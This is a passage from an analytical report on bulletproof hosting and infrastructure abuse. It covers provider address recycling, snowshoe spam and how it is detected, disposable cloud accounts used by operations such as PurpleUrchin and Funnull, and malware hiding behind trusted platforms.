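The researchers also looked for domains that moved together, linking two blocks when more than half of the domains in one had moved to the other. The largest group had 841 domains, mostly used to control spyware, and spanned 35 blocks in three networks between 2011 and 2016. Because the method joins separate moves into a chain, a domain could belong to the group without passing through all 35 blocks. The most any one domain passed through was ten.

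Such records also don't show who decided to move. A bulletproof host may have moved its customers, or a customer may have rented servers in several places and changed the DNS records itself. In two other groups, all the domain names followed the same pattern, and the researchers thought a single private customer was the more likely explanation.

### The recycling rate

A provider can also replace whole blocks of addresses. It takes a block with a bad reputation away from one customer, gives it to a legitimate one, and assigns the first customer a fresh block. Alrwais and colleagues suspected some providers of doing this to avoid blocklists, and devised a "recycling rate" to measure it:

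recycling rate = (blocks added + blocks dropped) / total blocks

The study calculated each network's rate between WHOIS snapshots taken ten days apart, then averaged the results. If a provider with 200 blocks adds 8 and drops 6 between two snapshots, its rate for that interval is (8 + 6) / 200, or 7%. An average of 7% would have put it among the five highest in the study. The highest was 19.7%, at a network where dropped blocks had lasted 45 days on average.

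A high rate is a reason to look more closely at a provider, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The researchers wanted to allow for legitimate growth, but a provider that adds 14 blocks and drops none also scores 7%. Small networks can score highly by chance. One of the top five had only about 25 blocks, so two changes between snapshots would give it a rate of 8%.

A low rate isn't reassuring either, because a provider that doesn't care about its reputation has no need to rotate addresses. Peg Tech, the network with the most detected blocks, had a rate of zero, although the software classified half of its sub-allocations as malicious. The researchers also found many online reports that it ignored complaints.

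### Deceived, negligent or complicit?

When a bulletproof reseller operates inside a provider's network, the provider may be deceived, negligent or complicit. A deceived provider does not know what its customer is doing. Most of the companies whose servers MaxiDed's merchants resold were in this position. A negligent provider has received good complaints, or could easily have read them, but has not followed them up. A complicit provider knows about the abuse and helps it continue.

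One unanswered complaint doesn't show whether a provider was deceived, negligent or complicit. The Dutch host had thousands of customers over the years and fewer than five people who wrote to them, so some complaints were bound to go unanswered. A better test is what a provider does after several well-documented complaints. If it removes the customer and the same customer does not return under another name, it was probably deceived. If complaints about many unrelated customers go unanswered, that suggests negligence. The strongest sign of complicity is that the provider helps a particular customer, for example by giving it a new address after a complaint. Alrwais and colleagues say a provider may also be complicit if it stops keeping accurate WHOIS records of its resellers' address blocks.

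Intermediaries under pressure often tell Spamhaus, "sorry, we had a really bad customer." *Bulletproof Hosting* (Arnold, 2026) explains how Spamhaus judges such excuses after blocklisting a company's addresses. An honest company quickly explains how the incident happened, what it did about it and how it will prevent another. A rogue one stalls until the customer has left, or offers an oddly narrow denial. For instance, it may say the customer no longer has access to "this network", which could be true if the customer has just moved to the provider's other network. Some address brokers lease the blocklisted addresses to new, unsuspecting customers, apparently to pressure Spamhaus into removing the listing.

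Even internal records may not show whether a host intended to enable abuse. Bijmans and colleagues saw a Dutch host that did as little as it could get away with, but they saw no upfront intent to enable abuse. They argue that outsiders should be slow to call a company bulletproof, because the word implies intent. That warning is fair, but the "more offshore" offer is hard to describe as mere lack of effort, so the same company can be negligent toward most of its customers and complicit with a few.

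Pressure on intermediaries can work without proof of intent. Arnold claims that even the most stubborn intermediaries eventually drop their rogue customers if Spamhaus lists enough of their addresses. Spamhaus has an interest in this conclusion and Arnold gives no figures, but the Dutch records partly support it. The Dutch host contacted the customer after 84% of Spamhaus's reports about botnet control servers, compared with 11% of all reports about such servers. But it sometimes responded to a spam listing by letting customers send email through unlisted addresses.

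### What the law requires after a notice

In the European Union, a host's liability also depends on what it knows. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as Worldstream summarizes it, a host is not liable for illegal material that a customer stores if the host doesn't know about it and, once it finds out, acts "expeditiously" to remove or block it. The host must offer a way to submit notices, give reasons when it restricts a customer, and tell the authorities about suspected serious crimes.

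The act does not define "expeditiously" as a number of hours. The two Dutch regulators that enforce it have had full powers only since February 4, 2025, according to ACM's *DSA Annual Report 2025*. The records of the raided host end in 2020, so they can't show whether the new rules would have changed its behavior.

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) sets out a formal notice procedure for copyright complaints. It protects a host from liability if the host promptly removes material after a valid notice, and the customer can dispute the removal with a counter-notice. Cloudflare restores the material if the counter-notice is valid, and follows a similar process for other kinds of abuse on sites it hosts. The main US law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into computers, but Bijmans and colleagues point out that it provides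 no tools for combating online abuse. The response to a complaint about a phishing page on an American server therefore depends heavily on the host's own policy.

### Why honest providers hesitate

Large hosts receive more complaints than people could read. OVHcloud received about 3.3 million between February and December 2024, according to *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)*, an outside transcription of the company's figures. Copyright complaints about sites hosted by Cloudflare rose from 11,000 in the second half of 2024 to about 125,000 in the first half of 2025, after the company worked with rights holders on illegal streaming, according to its *Innovating to address streaming abuse*. Cloudflare acted on 54,000 of these complaints and closed another 21,000 accounts after finding further signs of abuse.

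Many complaints are also useless. Of the 6,623 notices on which Worldstream took no action in 2025, 35% concerned material that was not on its network. Another 26% did not identify the material well enough, and 20% had too little evidence that it was illegal. In 17%, the material was already gone, and only 3% concerned material Worldstream considered legal and within its rules.

Some complaints are dishonest. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that people continue to exploit the DMCA procedure and increasingly use AI to do so. A host that removed everything on request would let them easily take down websites they dislike.

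A valid complaint can also concern an innocent customer. Bayer and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the domains used for phishing in their 2021 data, and 41% of those used to distribute malware, belonged to legitimate owners whose sites had been hacked. Ending the contract would punish the victim, when removing the malicious page and repairing the site would be enough. Suspending an IP address shared by several websites takes all of them offline.

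Blocklists can harm honest customers in the same way. In 2011 Spamhaus listed individual addresses belonging to the Dutch host. The host ignored the listings, so Spamhaus listed larger blocks of addresses and finally the host's whole network. The host then complained to the customer responsible that thousands of people could no longer send email.

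## How does spreading activity over many addresses defeat blocklists?

Spamhaus could put pressure on the Dutch host in 2011 because the spam came from one network. Such pressure is much less effective against a sender who rents a few addresses from each of many hosting companies. Snowshoe spamming spreads bulk email so thinly over addresses, domain names and providers that none of them looks abusive on its own. It is named after the snowshoe, which spreads a walker's weight to keep them from sinking.

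Bulletproof hosts such as yalishanda spread their servers in much the same way. Email is convenient for studying the tactic because recipients can count the messages.

### Rented addresses, not hacked ones

A botnet also spreads spam over many addresses, but its machines belong to people who don't know they are infected, whereas snowshoe spammers pay for theirs. Spamhaus' *A Snowshoe Winter* (2009) explains that an internet provider loses money on infected customers and wants the infection gone, while a host earns rent from a snowshoe customer. Some hosts were reluctant to act. Spammers also used the excuse that the sender was only a "customer of a customer", which encouraged hosts to cut off too little of the reseller chain.

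Rented servers are also easier to pass off as respectable. They keep the same addresses and identify themselves properly to other mail servers. Spamhaus' *Two month "snowshoe" trek results* (2009) says that messages from these servers looked at first glance like legitimate bulk email.

In February 2009, snowshoe spam made up 20–30% of all connections at typical mail servers for generic domains such as .com, second only to botnet spam. According to Cisco figures reported by eWeek, it made up 7% of all spam in November 2013 and 15% in April 2014. The 2009 figure is a share of connections and Cisco's are shares of spam, so we can't tell from them whether the practice declined in between.

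### The arithmetic

Suppose a spammer wants to send one million messages a day to a large email provider whose filter flags any address that sends more than 500 a day. The spammer needs 1,000,000 / 500 = 2,000 addresses to stay within the limit.

The email provider can respond by counting messages from whole blocks of addresses. If the spammer's 2,000 addresses fill eight blocks of about 250, each block sends 125,000 messages a day, which is easy to notice. But if the spammer has only eight addresses in each of 250 blocks, each block sends 4,000 a day. An honest company's newsletter could produce that many, so an alarm set low enough to catch the spammer would also flag the company.

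The provider could also count by hosting company, which works until the spammer rents from many of them.

| Where the 2,000 addresses are | Messages per address | Per block | Per hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 full blocks at one company | 500 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 250 blocks at one company | 500 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 250 blocks at 50 companies | 500 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

A host with thousands of honest customers may send far more than 20,000 messages a day. Each of the 50 companies also receives only about a fiftieth of the complaints, so it sees the spammer as a small nuisance.

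Real snowshoe spammers could send far more than 500 messages per address. Spamhaus quotes a 2009 offer of nine blocks of 256 addresses, spread over at least five providers, for $70,875 a month. Each block could send 8 million messages a day, or 31,250 per address. But the mail would go to many email providers, and each can count only what reaches its own servers. An email provider that received 1% of the mail would see about 310 messages a day from each address. A blocklist operator that gathers reports from many recipients is therefore much harder to fool than any one of them.

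### Grouping what belongs together

Defenders group addresses because new malicious machines keep appearing and their addresses may change, as Qian, Mao and colleagues (2010) explain in *On Network-level Clusters for Spam Detection*.

The simplest group to block is a range of neighboring addresses, so spammers learned to share ranges with other people. According to CircleID's *Snowshoe Spam* (2014), an account by a filter operator, they would take 50 addresses out of 256 so that the operator couldn't block all 256 without also blocking the other users. *Correlating Spam Activity with IP Address Characteristics* (Wilcox, Papadopoulos and Heidemann, 2010) found that when an internet provider blocks the whole range anyway, it cuts off a significant portion of the legitimate mail servers in that range.

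Defenders can instead group addresses by owner, if the WHOIS records are reliable. Spamhaus found that snowshoe ranges usually had no customer record, or one naming an obscure small company. A spammer with several such companies appears to be several customers.

Domain names can also link addresses to the same spammer. Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus rolls out anti-snowshoe filters* (2009) describes domain names that spammers seemed to have made from random words, such as dreamingdisposal.com, and registered through a privacy service that hid the owner's details. The messages may also match, although spammers varied the company name and postal address, and sometimes sent only an image so that filters had no text to compare.

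Investigators combine several kinds of link because no single kind is reliable. Cisco's *Walking in a Winter Wonderland* describes mapping one snowshoe operation by connecting its domains, email addresses and IP addresses.

Grouping addresses by network fails most clearly at the largest cloud companies. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 800,000 phishing emails and about 4 billion other emails that reached companies' inboxes during three months of 2020 and 2021. Blocking three networks belonging to Amazon and Microsoft would have stopped 31% of the phishing emails, but also 60% of the legitimate ones. Less than 0.1% of the email from each network was phishing.

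At the other extreme, 132 networks sent a high proportion of phishing in at least one of the three months, but only nine did so in all three. A list of bad networks from January 2020 would have been badly out of date a year later. Luo and colleagues therefore built a detector that recalculates each address's risk score every day from its recent phishing and legitimate mail. In nearly five months of live use, it increased the daily number of emails flagged as phishing by 3–5%, and manual checks found no false positives.

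The researchers acknowledge that phishers could evade their detector by sending a few messages from each of many addresses. Many evidently don't do this, since about half of the phishing in the study came from just 200 addresses.

### Finding the domains before the mail arrives

Sender authentication has given defenders a new way to connect addresses. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its email. A receiving server can check the list and reject mail from any other address. This makes it harder to forge someone else's domain, but a spammer can register a new domain and list its own servers as authorized senders.

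Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a sender is honest. Failing it was also weak evidence of fraud in January 2020. Luo and colleagues found that only 40% of legitimate emails from that month passed either SPF or DKIM, a related check that uses digital signatures, compared with 23% of phishing emails. Honest senders may have improved their settings since then.

However, a spammer who uses SPF has to publish information about its servers. *Melting the Snow* (van der Toorn, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2018) used this information to look for snowshoe domains before they appeared on blocklists. A domain that sends from hundreds of machines tends to have hundreds of address records or a very long SPF entry, while most domains have only a few short records.

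The researchers used daily measurements of more than 60% of the world's registered domains. They first picked out domains with unusually many records or unusually long text, up to the top 3%. They then classified each candidate with a machine-learning model that used 35 features, such as the domain's number of addresses, networks and mail servers. They trained the model on domains from existing blocklists and an equal number of popular websites.

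The classifier was tuned to avoid false alarms, since losing an important email is worse than receiving spam. In a test, 98.4% of the domains it flagged were on blocklists, but it missed 54% of the blocklisted domains.

From May 24 to September 5, 2017, van der Toorn and colleagues ran the system every day. It flagged 35,004 domains, and 93% of them were on a blocklist at some point in the trial. Some of this agreement is expected, because the classifier had learned from blocklists, and most of the domains were already listed or were listed within two days. The better evidence is the 1,972 domains (5.6%) that the system flagged at least two days before they appeared on a blocklist. It flagged 949 of these at least 60 days ahead. The longest lead was 104 days, the length of the trial, so some leads might have been longer in a longer trial. Another 2,327 domains never appeared on a blocklist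 during the trial and could be false alarms or very early detections.

SURFnet, which filters email for most Dutch universities, tested the list for three months. Its filter gives each message a score and marks it as spam at five points. The trial found 1,135 messages that scored below five and contained a domain flagged by the list but not yet on any blocklist. Adding two points for the flagged domain would have marked 52% of them, or about 590 messages, as spam. This is a small number for a national network, and the researchers couldn't read the messages to confirm they were spam. SURFnet still decided to use the list with the two-point score, because its other checks had missed these messages.

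In *Early Detection of Spam Domains with Passive DNS and SPF*, Fernandez, Korczyński and Duda (2022) drew a graph linking each newly registered domain to the addresses and other domains named in its SPF entry. If 20 domains authorize the same range of addresses and 15 of them are on spam blocklists, that range has a "toxicity" of 15/20, or 0.75, and the other five domains become suspect. The highest toxicity among a domain's connections was by far the most useful feature in their classifier.

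The classifier caught 85% of spam domains while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of legitimate ones. It caught about 75% from a single DNS query, possibly before the domain had sent any mail. But only about 1.5% of new domains with SPF entries in the study's data were on spam blocklists. Among 10,000 such domains, the classifier would catch about 128 of the 150 spam domains and could also flag up to 98 of the 9,850 legitimate ones. With that many mistakes, an operator would do better to follow SURFnet and add a few points to a message's spam score than to block every flagged domain.

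### How Spamhaus lists snowshoe senders

In October 2009 Spamhaus started CSS, an automatic list for snowshoe spam, because listing the addresses by hand was too slow. Two months later it said CSS had more than doubled the effectiveness of its main blocklist, and that many hosts had ended contracts with spammers after noticing the listings. It gave no detailed figures for either claim.

CSS originally stood for Composite Snow-Shoe and now stands for Combined Spam Sources, because the list also covers hacked machines and other bad senders. An address can be listed without sending a large volume of mail. Word to the Wise's *What causes Spamhaus CSS listings* (2012) attributes a listing to many small signs that would mean little separately. Sending mail to a spamtrap, an address that never asked for any, isn't required for a listing and isn't enough to cause one.

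The Combined Spam Sources (CSS) blocklist records IPv4 addresses one at a time, according to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*. A listing normally expires three days after the last detection, which limits the harm to the next customer who rents the address. Owners can remove a listing themselves, within limits, but the system will restore it if the problem continues. Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)* gives the list's normal size as 2 to 4 million listings, with 300,000 to 400,000 added each day. If the list's size is stable, dividing it by the daily additions gives an average listing life of 5 to 13 days.

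Spamhaus staff still list larger ranges by hand. Their main blocklist has a category for "snowshoe spam ranges", and one sign of such a range is that its owner's identity is unclear or keeps changing. Levine (2021) explained to other network operators in *IP reputation lookup (prefix not single IP)* that staff start with single addresses and may widen a listing to 256 addresses or more if they see a pattern of abuse.

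### Does IPv6 make spreading free?

IPv6, the newer address format, uses 128-bit addresses instead of IPv4's 32-bit ones. Even a /64, the smallest block that providers normally give a customer, contains 2^64 addresses, or about 18 quintillion. A spammer could use a new address for every message without running out.

Spamhaus therefore lists IPv6 addresses in blocks of /64 or larger. All 2,000 addresses in the earlier example would count as one sender if they were in the same /64. The spammer would need 2,000 /64s to count as 2,000 senders, but a single customer may have that many, because registry rules allow a provider to assign one site a /48, which contains 65,536 of them. If Spamhaus sees spam from very many /64s in one network, it can list a larger block.

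Blocklisting a whole IPv6 /64 depends on providers following the standard of giving each customer a separate one. Some providers put several customers in one /64, so one customer's spam can get all of them listed. Spamhaus advises honest customers in this position to ask for their own /64.

### What spreading costs

At the 2009 price of $70,875 a month for 2,304 addresses, each address cost about $31. A spammer using the full advertised capacity would have paid about $33 per million messages. Sending only 500 messages a day from each address would have raised the cost per million to about $2,050, or 62 times as much. A plan with less capacity would presumably have been cheaper, so the difference was probably smaller, but the spammer would still have needed all the addresses.

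Every rental and domain also needs an account, contact details, a payment and a working configuration. Reusing any of these creates a link that can expose the spammer's other rentals and domains. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) lists several links between domains, including a shared account, payment card or hosting provider. In January 2026 ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, announced work on a policy that would require registrars to look for associated domains whenever they find a malicious one. Spamhaus supports the policy and says most leading registrars already do this, but warns that a registrar selling through resellers may know very little about the final customer.

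Hosting companies have a similar problem. In the example with 250 blocks, each of the 50 companies holds five of the rentals and can compare payment details only for those five. The email provider receives mail from all 250 blocks but has no payment details for any of them.

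## Where do disposable accounts at large cloud companies come from?

A bulletproof host that spreads its servers across many rentals needs accounts to rent them with. MaxiDed's merchants mostly signed up as ordinary customers and paid for their servers. A large cloud company can make that difficult by closing an account and refusing to open another under the same name or card. Some hosts therefore rent through accounts that belong to other people or use fake identities, and they expect to lose each account soon.

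### Who pays for a disposable account?

These accounts have a handful of common sources, and the loss falls on different people in each case.

| Source | Who usually bears the loss | What tends to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen payment card | The cloud company, once the cardholder disputes the charge | The dispute, or the same card on several accounts |
| Person paid to lend an identity | The cloud company if nobody pays the bill, though the lender may owe the debt | Contact or payment details shared with other accounts |
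| Hijacked customer account | The customer, unless the cloud company waives the bill | An unexpected charge, or servers the customer didn't create |
| Free trial | The cloud company | Many similar sign-ups, or machines that always run at the trial's limit |
| Account bought in bulk | Whoever lost out when the seller obtained it | Similarities to other accounts from the same batch |

Large cloud companies often bill monthly, after the customer has used the servers. If an account lasts only two weeks, its user may leave before the first bill arrives. A stolen card can go undetected for longer than that, because the cardholder first has to notice the charge.

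People who lend their identities, often called account mules, are harder to catch at sign-up because the name belongs to a real person who agreed to its use. A hijacked account looks legitimate because it has an honest customer's payment history, but that customer also sees the bills and may notice the extra charges. Sellers who offer accounts in bulk have already obtained them by one of the other methods.

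How long an account has to last depends on its purpose. Richard Hummel of the network security company NETSCOUT told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic, seems good at cycling through new cloud accounts. Even if the attackers can use an account for only an hour, he said, they have "already done their damage". A fake investment site needs more time, because its victims may pay in over weeks.

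### 130,000 accounts for mining cryptocurrency

The best-documented case of automated sign-up is PurpleUrchin, an operation that used free accounts at several cloud services to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Sysdig reported it in October 2022, after finding about 2,000 accounts at Heroku, 900 at Buddy and 30 at GitHub. All three services gave developers some free computing time.

*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* (2023), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, counts far more accounts, over 130,000 at several services. It attributes the operation to a group in South Africa, which Unit 42 named Automated Libra. At the peak in November 2022, the group's software was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute. At that rate, creating 130,000 accounts would take 18 to 30 days. Unit 42 inferred from unpaid bills on some of the accounts that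 the group had also used stolen or fake cards.

Both companies uncovered the accounts through the group's software. Sysdig's scanner flagged a program the group had left on Docker Hub, a public site for sharing packaged software, and Unit 42 analyzed more than 250 GB of the group's packaged programs. The same code ran on all the accounts, though they looked separate to the services that hosted them.

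Sysdig estimated that it would cost a provider more than $100,000 for the group to mine one coin of the cryptocurrency Monero, then worth roughly $150. Honest users also lost out when Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022, citing the effort it was spending on fraud and abuse.

### What sellers advertise on Telegram

People who can't create accounts at this rate can buy servers from someone else. The Telegram study by Ricaldi and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the most recent attempt to measure how much of this is for sale. It used messages from 167 groups and channels, which the original collectors had found through three cybercrime forums, keyword searches, and links in other messages. Ricaldi and colleagues trained their classifier on the words in 261 messages they had labeled by hand.

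Of the messages that the classifier identified as advertising infrastructure, 81% offered a way to send bulk email, the most common product. About 60% offered hosting and 11% offered a VPS. These shares overlap because the average message advertised about two products. Among the hosting advertisements, 62% made bulletproof claims, compared with 38% overall.

The classifier labeled 123,767 messages as hosting offers, which is probably much too high. In samples checked by hand, that label was correct 72% of the time in the kind of community the classifier had been trained on and 41% of the time elsewhere. If those rates hold for the whole collection, between about 51,000 and 90,000 of the messages actually offered hosting. One community also posted half of all the infrastructure advertisements, so the percentages partly reflect the habits of its 562 sellers.

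The study doesn't measure the trade in accounts. The researchers dropped their categories for account creation and phone verification because they found too few examples to label reliably. The shortage may reflect the groups they sampled more than the size of the trade.

Two of the paraphrased advertisements are still suggestive. One offered "stock" at several commercial email services, including Amazon's, in all regions. This sounds like access to existing accounts, because Amazon's customers normally sign up with Amazon directly. The other offered a VPS with 4 GB of memory for $4 a month and one with 8 GB for $7, while MaxiDed's median price for an ordinary VPS was $25. A seller who doesn't pay for the machines could easily charge $4, but so could a legitimate low-cost host or a scammer with no servers.

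### How Funnull used Amazon and Microsoft

The best-known recent case is Funnull, a company registered in the Philippines that describes itself as a content delivery network (CDN). A CDN keeps servers in many places so that a website's visitors can connect to one nearby. Funnull did this for fake trading platforms, gambling sites and copies of luxury retailers' websites. It was called Anjie CDN until about 2022. The former owner blamed "villains" for persuading the owner's family to sell, in a message that KrebsOnSecurity found on one of the company's old sites.

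Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering*, published in January 2025, reports that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 IP addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Silent Push, which sells data on malicious servers, coined the term "infrastructure laundering" for renting IP addresses from mainstream clouds and connecting them to criminal customers' websites.

Funnull connected its customers' websites to rented servers with CNAME records, which are DNS records that make one name an alias for another. For example, a fake trading platform's domain is an alias for a name that Funnull controls, which is an alias for a second Funnull name. The second name points to the numerical address of a server, such as one rented from Amazon. If Amazon shuts the server down, Funnull changes the last record, and every website that depends on it moves at once without the customers doing anything. The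 FBI's *Infrastructure Used to Manage Domains Related to Cryptocurrency Investment Fraud Scams* (2025) describes hundreds of domains moving from one address to another on the same day.

The aliases also made Funnull traceable, because anyone who looked up the final names received a list of the addresses then in use, regardless of whose account had rented them. Over a few weeks in the fall of 2024, Silent Push traced the aliases back to more than 200,000 website names. Software had generated over 95% of these names.

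In December 2024, nearly 40% of Funnull's addresses belonged to Amazon and Microsoft, whose networks few defenders would block. That would be about 170 of the 438 addresses in a snapshot from that month. Only 20 of the 438 were in the United States, so most of the addresses rented from the two companies must have been in data centers abroad, probably in Asia.

Silent Push says that most of the Amazon and Microsoft addresses lasted a few weeks at most, and some only days. If Funnull had kept 170 addresses running at all times and replaced each after three weeks, it would have needed almost 3,000 a year, about twice as many as Silent Push counted over several years. Either December was unusually busy or a minority of the addresses lasted much longer. Silent Push also says that some Microsoft addresses remained connected to Funnull for "significant periods of time."

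### Should the providers have seen a single customer?

Silent Push mainly criticizes Amazon and Microsoft for repeatedly removing addresses without tracing them to one customer. Its researcher Zach Edwards told KrebsOnSecurity that Amazon had caught the activity more than 1,200 times but had not connected the addresses to the same Chinese CDN. He wanted hosting companies to reclaim all of such a customer's addresses at once and ban it from renting again.

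Amazon replied that it had been suspending the accounts before it saw the research and had since suspended more. It denied profiting from Funnull, saying that the accounts were fraudulent and that Amazon loses money because Funnull "never actually pays" for what it uses. Amazon also complained that the researchers had not reported their findings to its abuse team, and that it had first heard of the findings from a journalist. Microsoft said only that it enforces its rules and encourages people to report suspicious activity.

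Amazon's claim that it loses money on these accounts is a good answer to the charge that it ignored the abuse for profit, but it doesn't explain why the company failed to connect the accounts. If Amazon loses money on each one, it has more reason to look for others.

How hard it would have been for Amazon to recognize Funnull depends on what the accounts had in common. According to Silent Push, Amazon may have seen only many separate "IP mules" who set up or acquired accounts without revealing whom they were for. Unless the accounts shared payment or contact details, Silent Push thinks Amazon could have recognized Funnull only by monitoring its aliases and checking whether newly rented addresses appeared behind them. That would be fairly demanding with as many customers as Amazon has, because the aliases are in Funnull's DNS records, not Amazon's. The criticism is strongest for the later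 rentals, because after the first few cases Amazon could have known which aliases to watch, and Silent Push was already tracking them from outside.

Nobody has publicly established how Funnull got the accounts. Edwards took Amazon's reply as confirmation that Funnull used account mules. In its published statement, Amazon mentioned only "fraudulently-acquired accounts", which could equally mean accounts opened with stolen cards or hijacked from customers. It declined to tell Edwards which of these it meant, and didn't say how many accounts were involved or how much it lost.

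Amazon also objected to the word "laundering" because it implied that Amazon made the traffic look legitimate. It argued that its addresses are no harder to block than anyone else's. That is true of a single known address, but blocking a whole range would also block the honest customers who share it. Funnull benefited from this whether or not Amazon did anything wrong.

Infrastructure launderers and agile bulletproof hosts both expect takedowns, so that expectation does little to distinguish them, although Silent Push also cites it as a difference. A more important difference is that MaxiDed's merchants generally paid their providers, while Funnull, by Amazon's account, did not. A host that doesn't pay for its servers can tolerate losing them much more often, as long as it can keep getting accounts.

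### The sanctions of May 2025

On May 29, 2025, the US government imposed sanctions on Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. The sanctions froze any US property they had and generally barred Americans from doing business with them. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam websites reported to the FBI. In these scams, known as "pig butchering", a stranger gains a victim's trust online and persuades them to invest through a fake trading platform. American victims of the sites had reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

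Those two figures imply roughly 1,300 victims, which is few for a network that the FBI connected to more than 332,000 domains. The $200 million total is also small next to the $5.8 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2024, according to FBI figures cited by KrebsOnSecurity. If most of the reported websites used Funnull, one would expect it to account for more than about 3% of a single year's losses. Perhaps many victims never identified the website they used, or investigators counted only losses they could tie to a particular domain. The Treasury says the $200 million is likely an underestimate because many victims don't report the crime.

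The Treasury says Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, while Amazon says it was never paid. Both may be right, because Funnull also used other suppliers, including hosting companies in Hong Kong. By "purchasing", the Treasury may also mean only that Funnull ordered the addresses, whether or not the payments went through.

On the day of the sanctions, Edwards told KrebsOnSecurity that Microsoft's addresses had disappeared from Funnull's network but Amazon's remained, including one that seemed to have been there since 2023. Amazon said it had stopped "hundreds of attempts" by the group that year. Both statements can be true, because a company can block most attempts and still overlook some servers.

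### What has become of Funnull?

The sanctions did not immediately cut Liu off from American technology companies. In July 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that accounts connected to Liu were still open at PayPal, Facebook, GitHub and X. Meta and LinkedIn removed the accounts on their platforms after KrebsOnSecurity asked for comment. Some of these accounts were in Liu's own name or used nicknames listed in the sanctions, so they should have been much easier to find than a cloud account in a mule's name.

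Funnull's public business largely stalled after the sanctions, according to *Funnull Resurfaces*, an analysis by the Chinese security company QiAnXin XLab. But it continued under other names. Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (April 2026) describes several front companies that don't mention Funnull. One of them, Bole CDN, claims to have served 10,000 customers since 2015, although its domain was registered in March 2025, two months before the sanctions. Many of the network's sites now block US visitors with a message that the region "has been denied", and its operators have expanded into Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian markets.

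Funnull also made its aliases harder to follow. It used to rely on nine fairly stable domains for them, several of which contained its name or initials. By April 2026, Silent Push had found more than 175 alias domains with random names. A provider that monitored only the original nine would miss most of the network.

The network has kept using the large clouds. Silent Push says it exploits services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare through stolen or otherwise illicit accounts. Microsoft's addresses disappeared in the spring but later returned, and one alias used them from June to November 2025. Another alias used addresses from nearly 40 different networks in 2025, including Amazon's, and these addresses typically lasted about a month.

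A few lasted much longer. One Amazon address stayed connected to the network for seven straight months in 2025, and another for five. These figures come from DNS records, which can keep pointing to an address after the provider has closed the server there, so they may overstate how long the servers worked. Even so, nobody acted on a public record of a sanctioned company's network for seven months.

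Researchers have since connected Funnull to attacks that put malicious code on other people's websites. It had already done this in 2024, when it acquired Polyfill, a code library used by tens of thousands of websites, and altered it to send their visitors to scam and gambling sites. Socket's *FUNNULL Campaign* describes an operation, active since at least December 2025, that infects Vietnamese film and comic sites, mainly to steal data and cryptocurrency from iPhone users. kabir.au's *Uncovering a Live Watering Hole Attack* (2026) also links Funnull to the most recent case, in which a drone equipment shop began serving malicious code through a compromised library on September 3, 2026.

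## How do trusted platforms and short-lived servers shield an attacker's main systems?

A rented server that its owner may switch off within days is a bad place to keep stolen data or the controls of a botnet. Attackers therefore hide the main server behind something disposable that victims' computers contact instead. This may be a page on a service that defenders need for their own work, such as Google Drive or GitHub, or a cheap server that only passes traffic on. Many attackers use both.

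### Living off trusted sites

Security researchers call the use of popular services as cover "living off trusted sites". Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023) divides it into four categories, which often overlap. The last column gives the share of malware families in each category, counting only families that used such services.

| Use | How it works | Example | Share |
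|---|---|---|---|
| Full command and control | The attacker and the malware leave messages for each other on the service and never connect directly | GIMMICK, through Google Drive | 29% |
| Dead drop | The malware reads a public page to learn the current address of its command-and-control server | Vidar, through Mastodon profiles | 24% |
| Payload delivery | The victim's computer downloads malware from the service | GuLoader, from Google Drive | 27% |
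| Exfiltration | The malware sends stolen data out through the service | Snake Keylogger, through Telegram | 47% |

In data from 2021 and 2022, a quarter of more than 400 malware families used legitimate services in at least one of these ways. The share was 37% among infostealers, which collect passwords and other data and send them to the attacker. Two-thirds of the families that used any such service used more than one. These figures are shares of malware families, not of infections, so a rare family counts as much as a common one. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes the practice as widespread among both criminals and state-sponsored groups, but doesn't repeat the count.

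Trusted platforms appeal to attackers because a new account usually costs nothing and involves little vetting, and the service rarely goes down. *From Cracks to Crooks* (2025), a study of malware spread through YouTube, found that attackers mostly kept their files on mainstream file-sharing sites, especially MediaFire. They put the malware in encrypted archives, which a virus scanner can't read without the password. They also moved the files to other sites and changed the download links.

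### Why defenders can't simply block these services

Blocking an IP address at a large platform can cut off many legitimate websites. Richard Hummel of NETSCOUT told KrebsOnSecurity that "a single IP can host thousands or tens of thousands of domains."

Encryption makes it hard to block only the malicious content on a trusted platform. A company's firewall can see that one of its computers contacted Google, but normally not which document the computer opened or who owns it. Datadog Security Labs' *From IRC to instant messaging* points out that blocking Telegram or Discord entirely could be impractical because many organizations use them for valid reasons.

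A company can still block the services that its own staff don't use, and Recorded Future recommends starting there. For the others, it has to consider how each service is being used. It is normal for an accountant to open Google Drive in a browser, but suspicious if an unfamiliar program on the same computer contacts Telegram and then immediately connects to an unknown IP address, because malware using a dead drop does this. Companies can also decrypt and inspect their employees' traffic, though this reduces privacy, and search computers and their logs for signs of infection that don't show up in network traffic.

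These methods work best for a company that knows what its normal traffic looks like and has staff to investigate the exceptions. Many small firms lack both the knowledge and the staff, so they depend on the platform to find the abuse.

### A spying campaign run through Google Sheets

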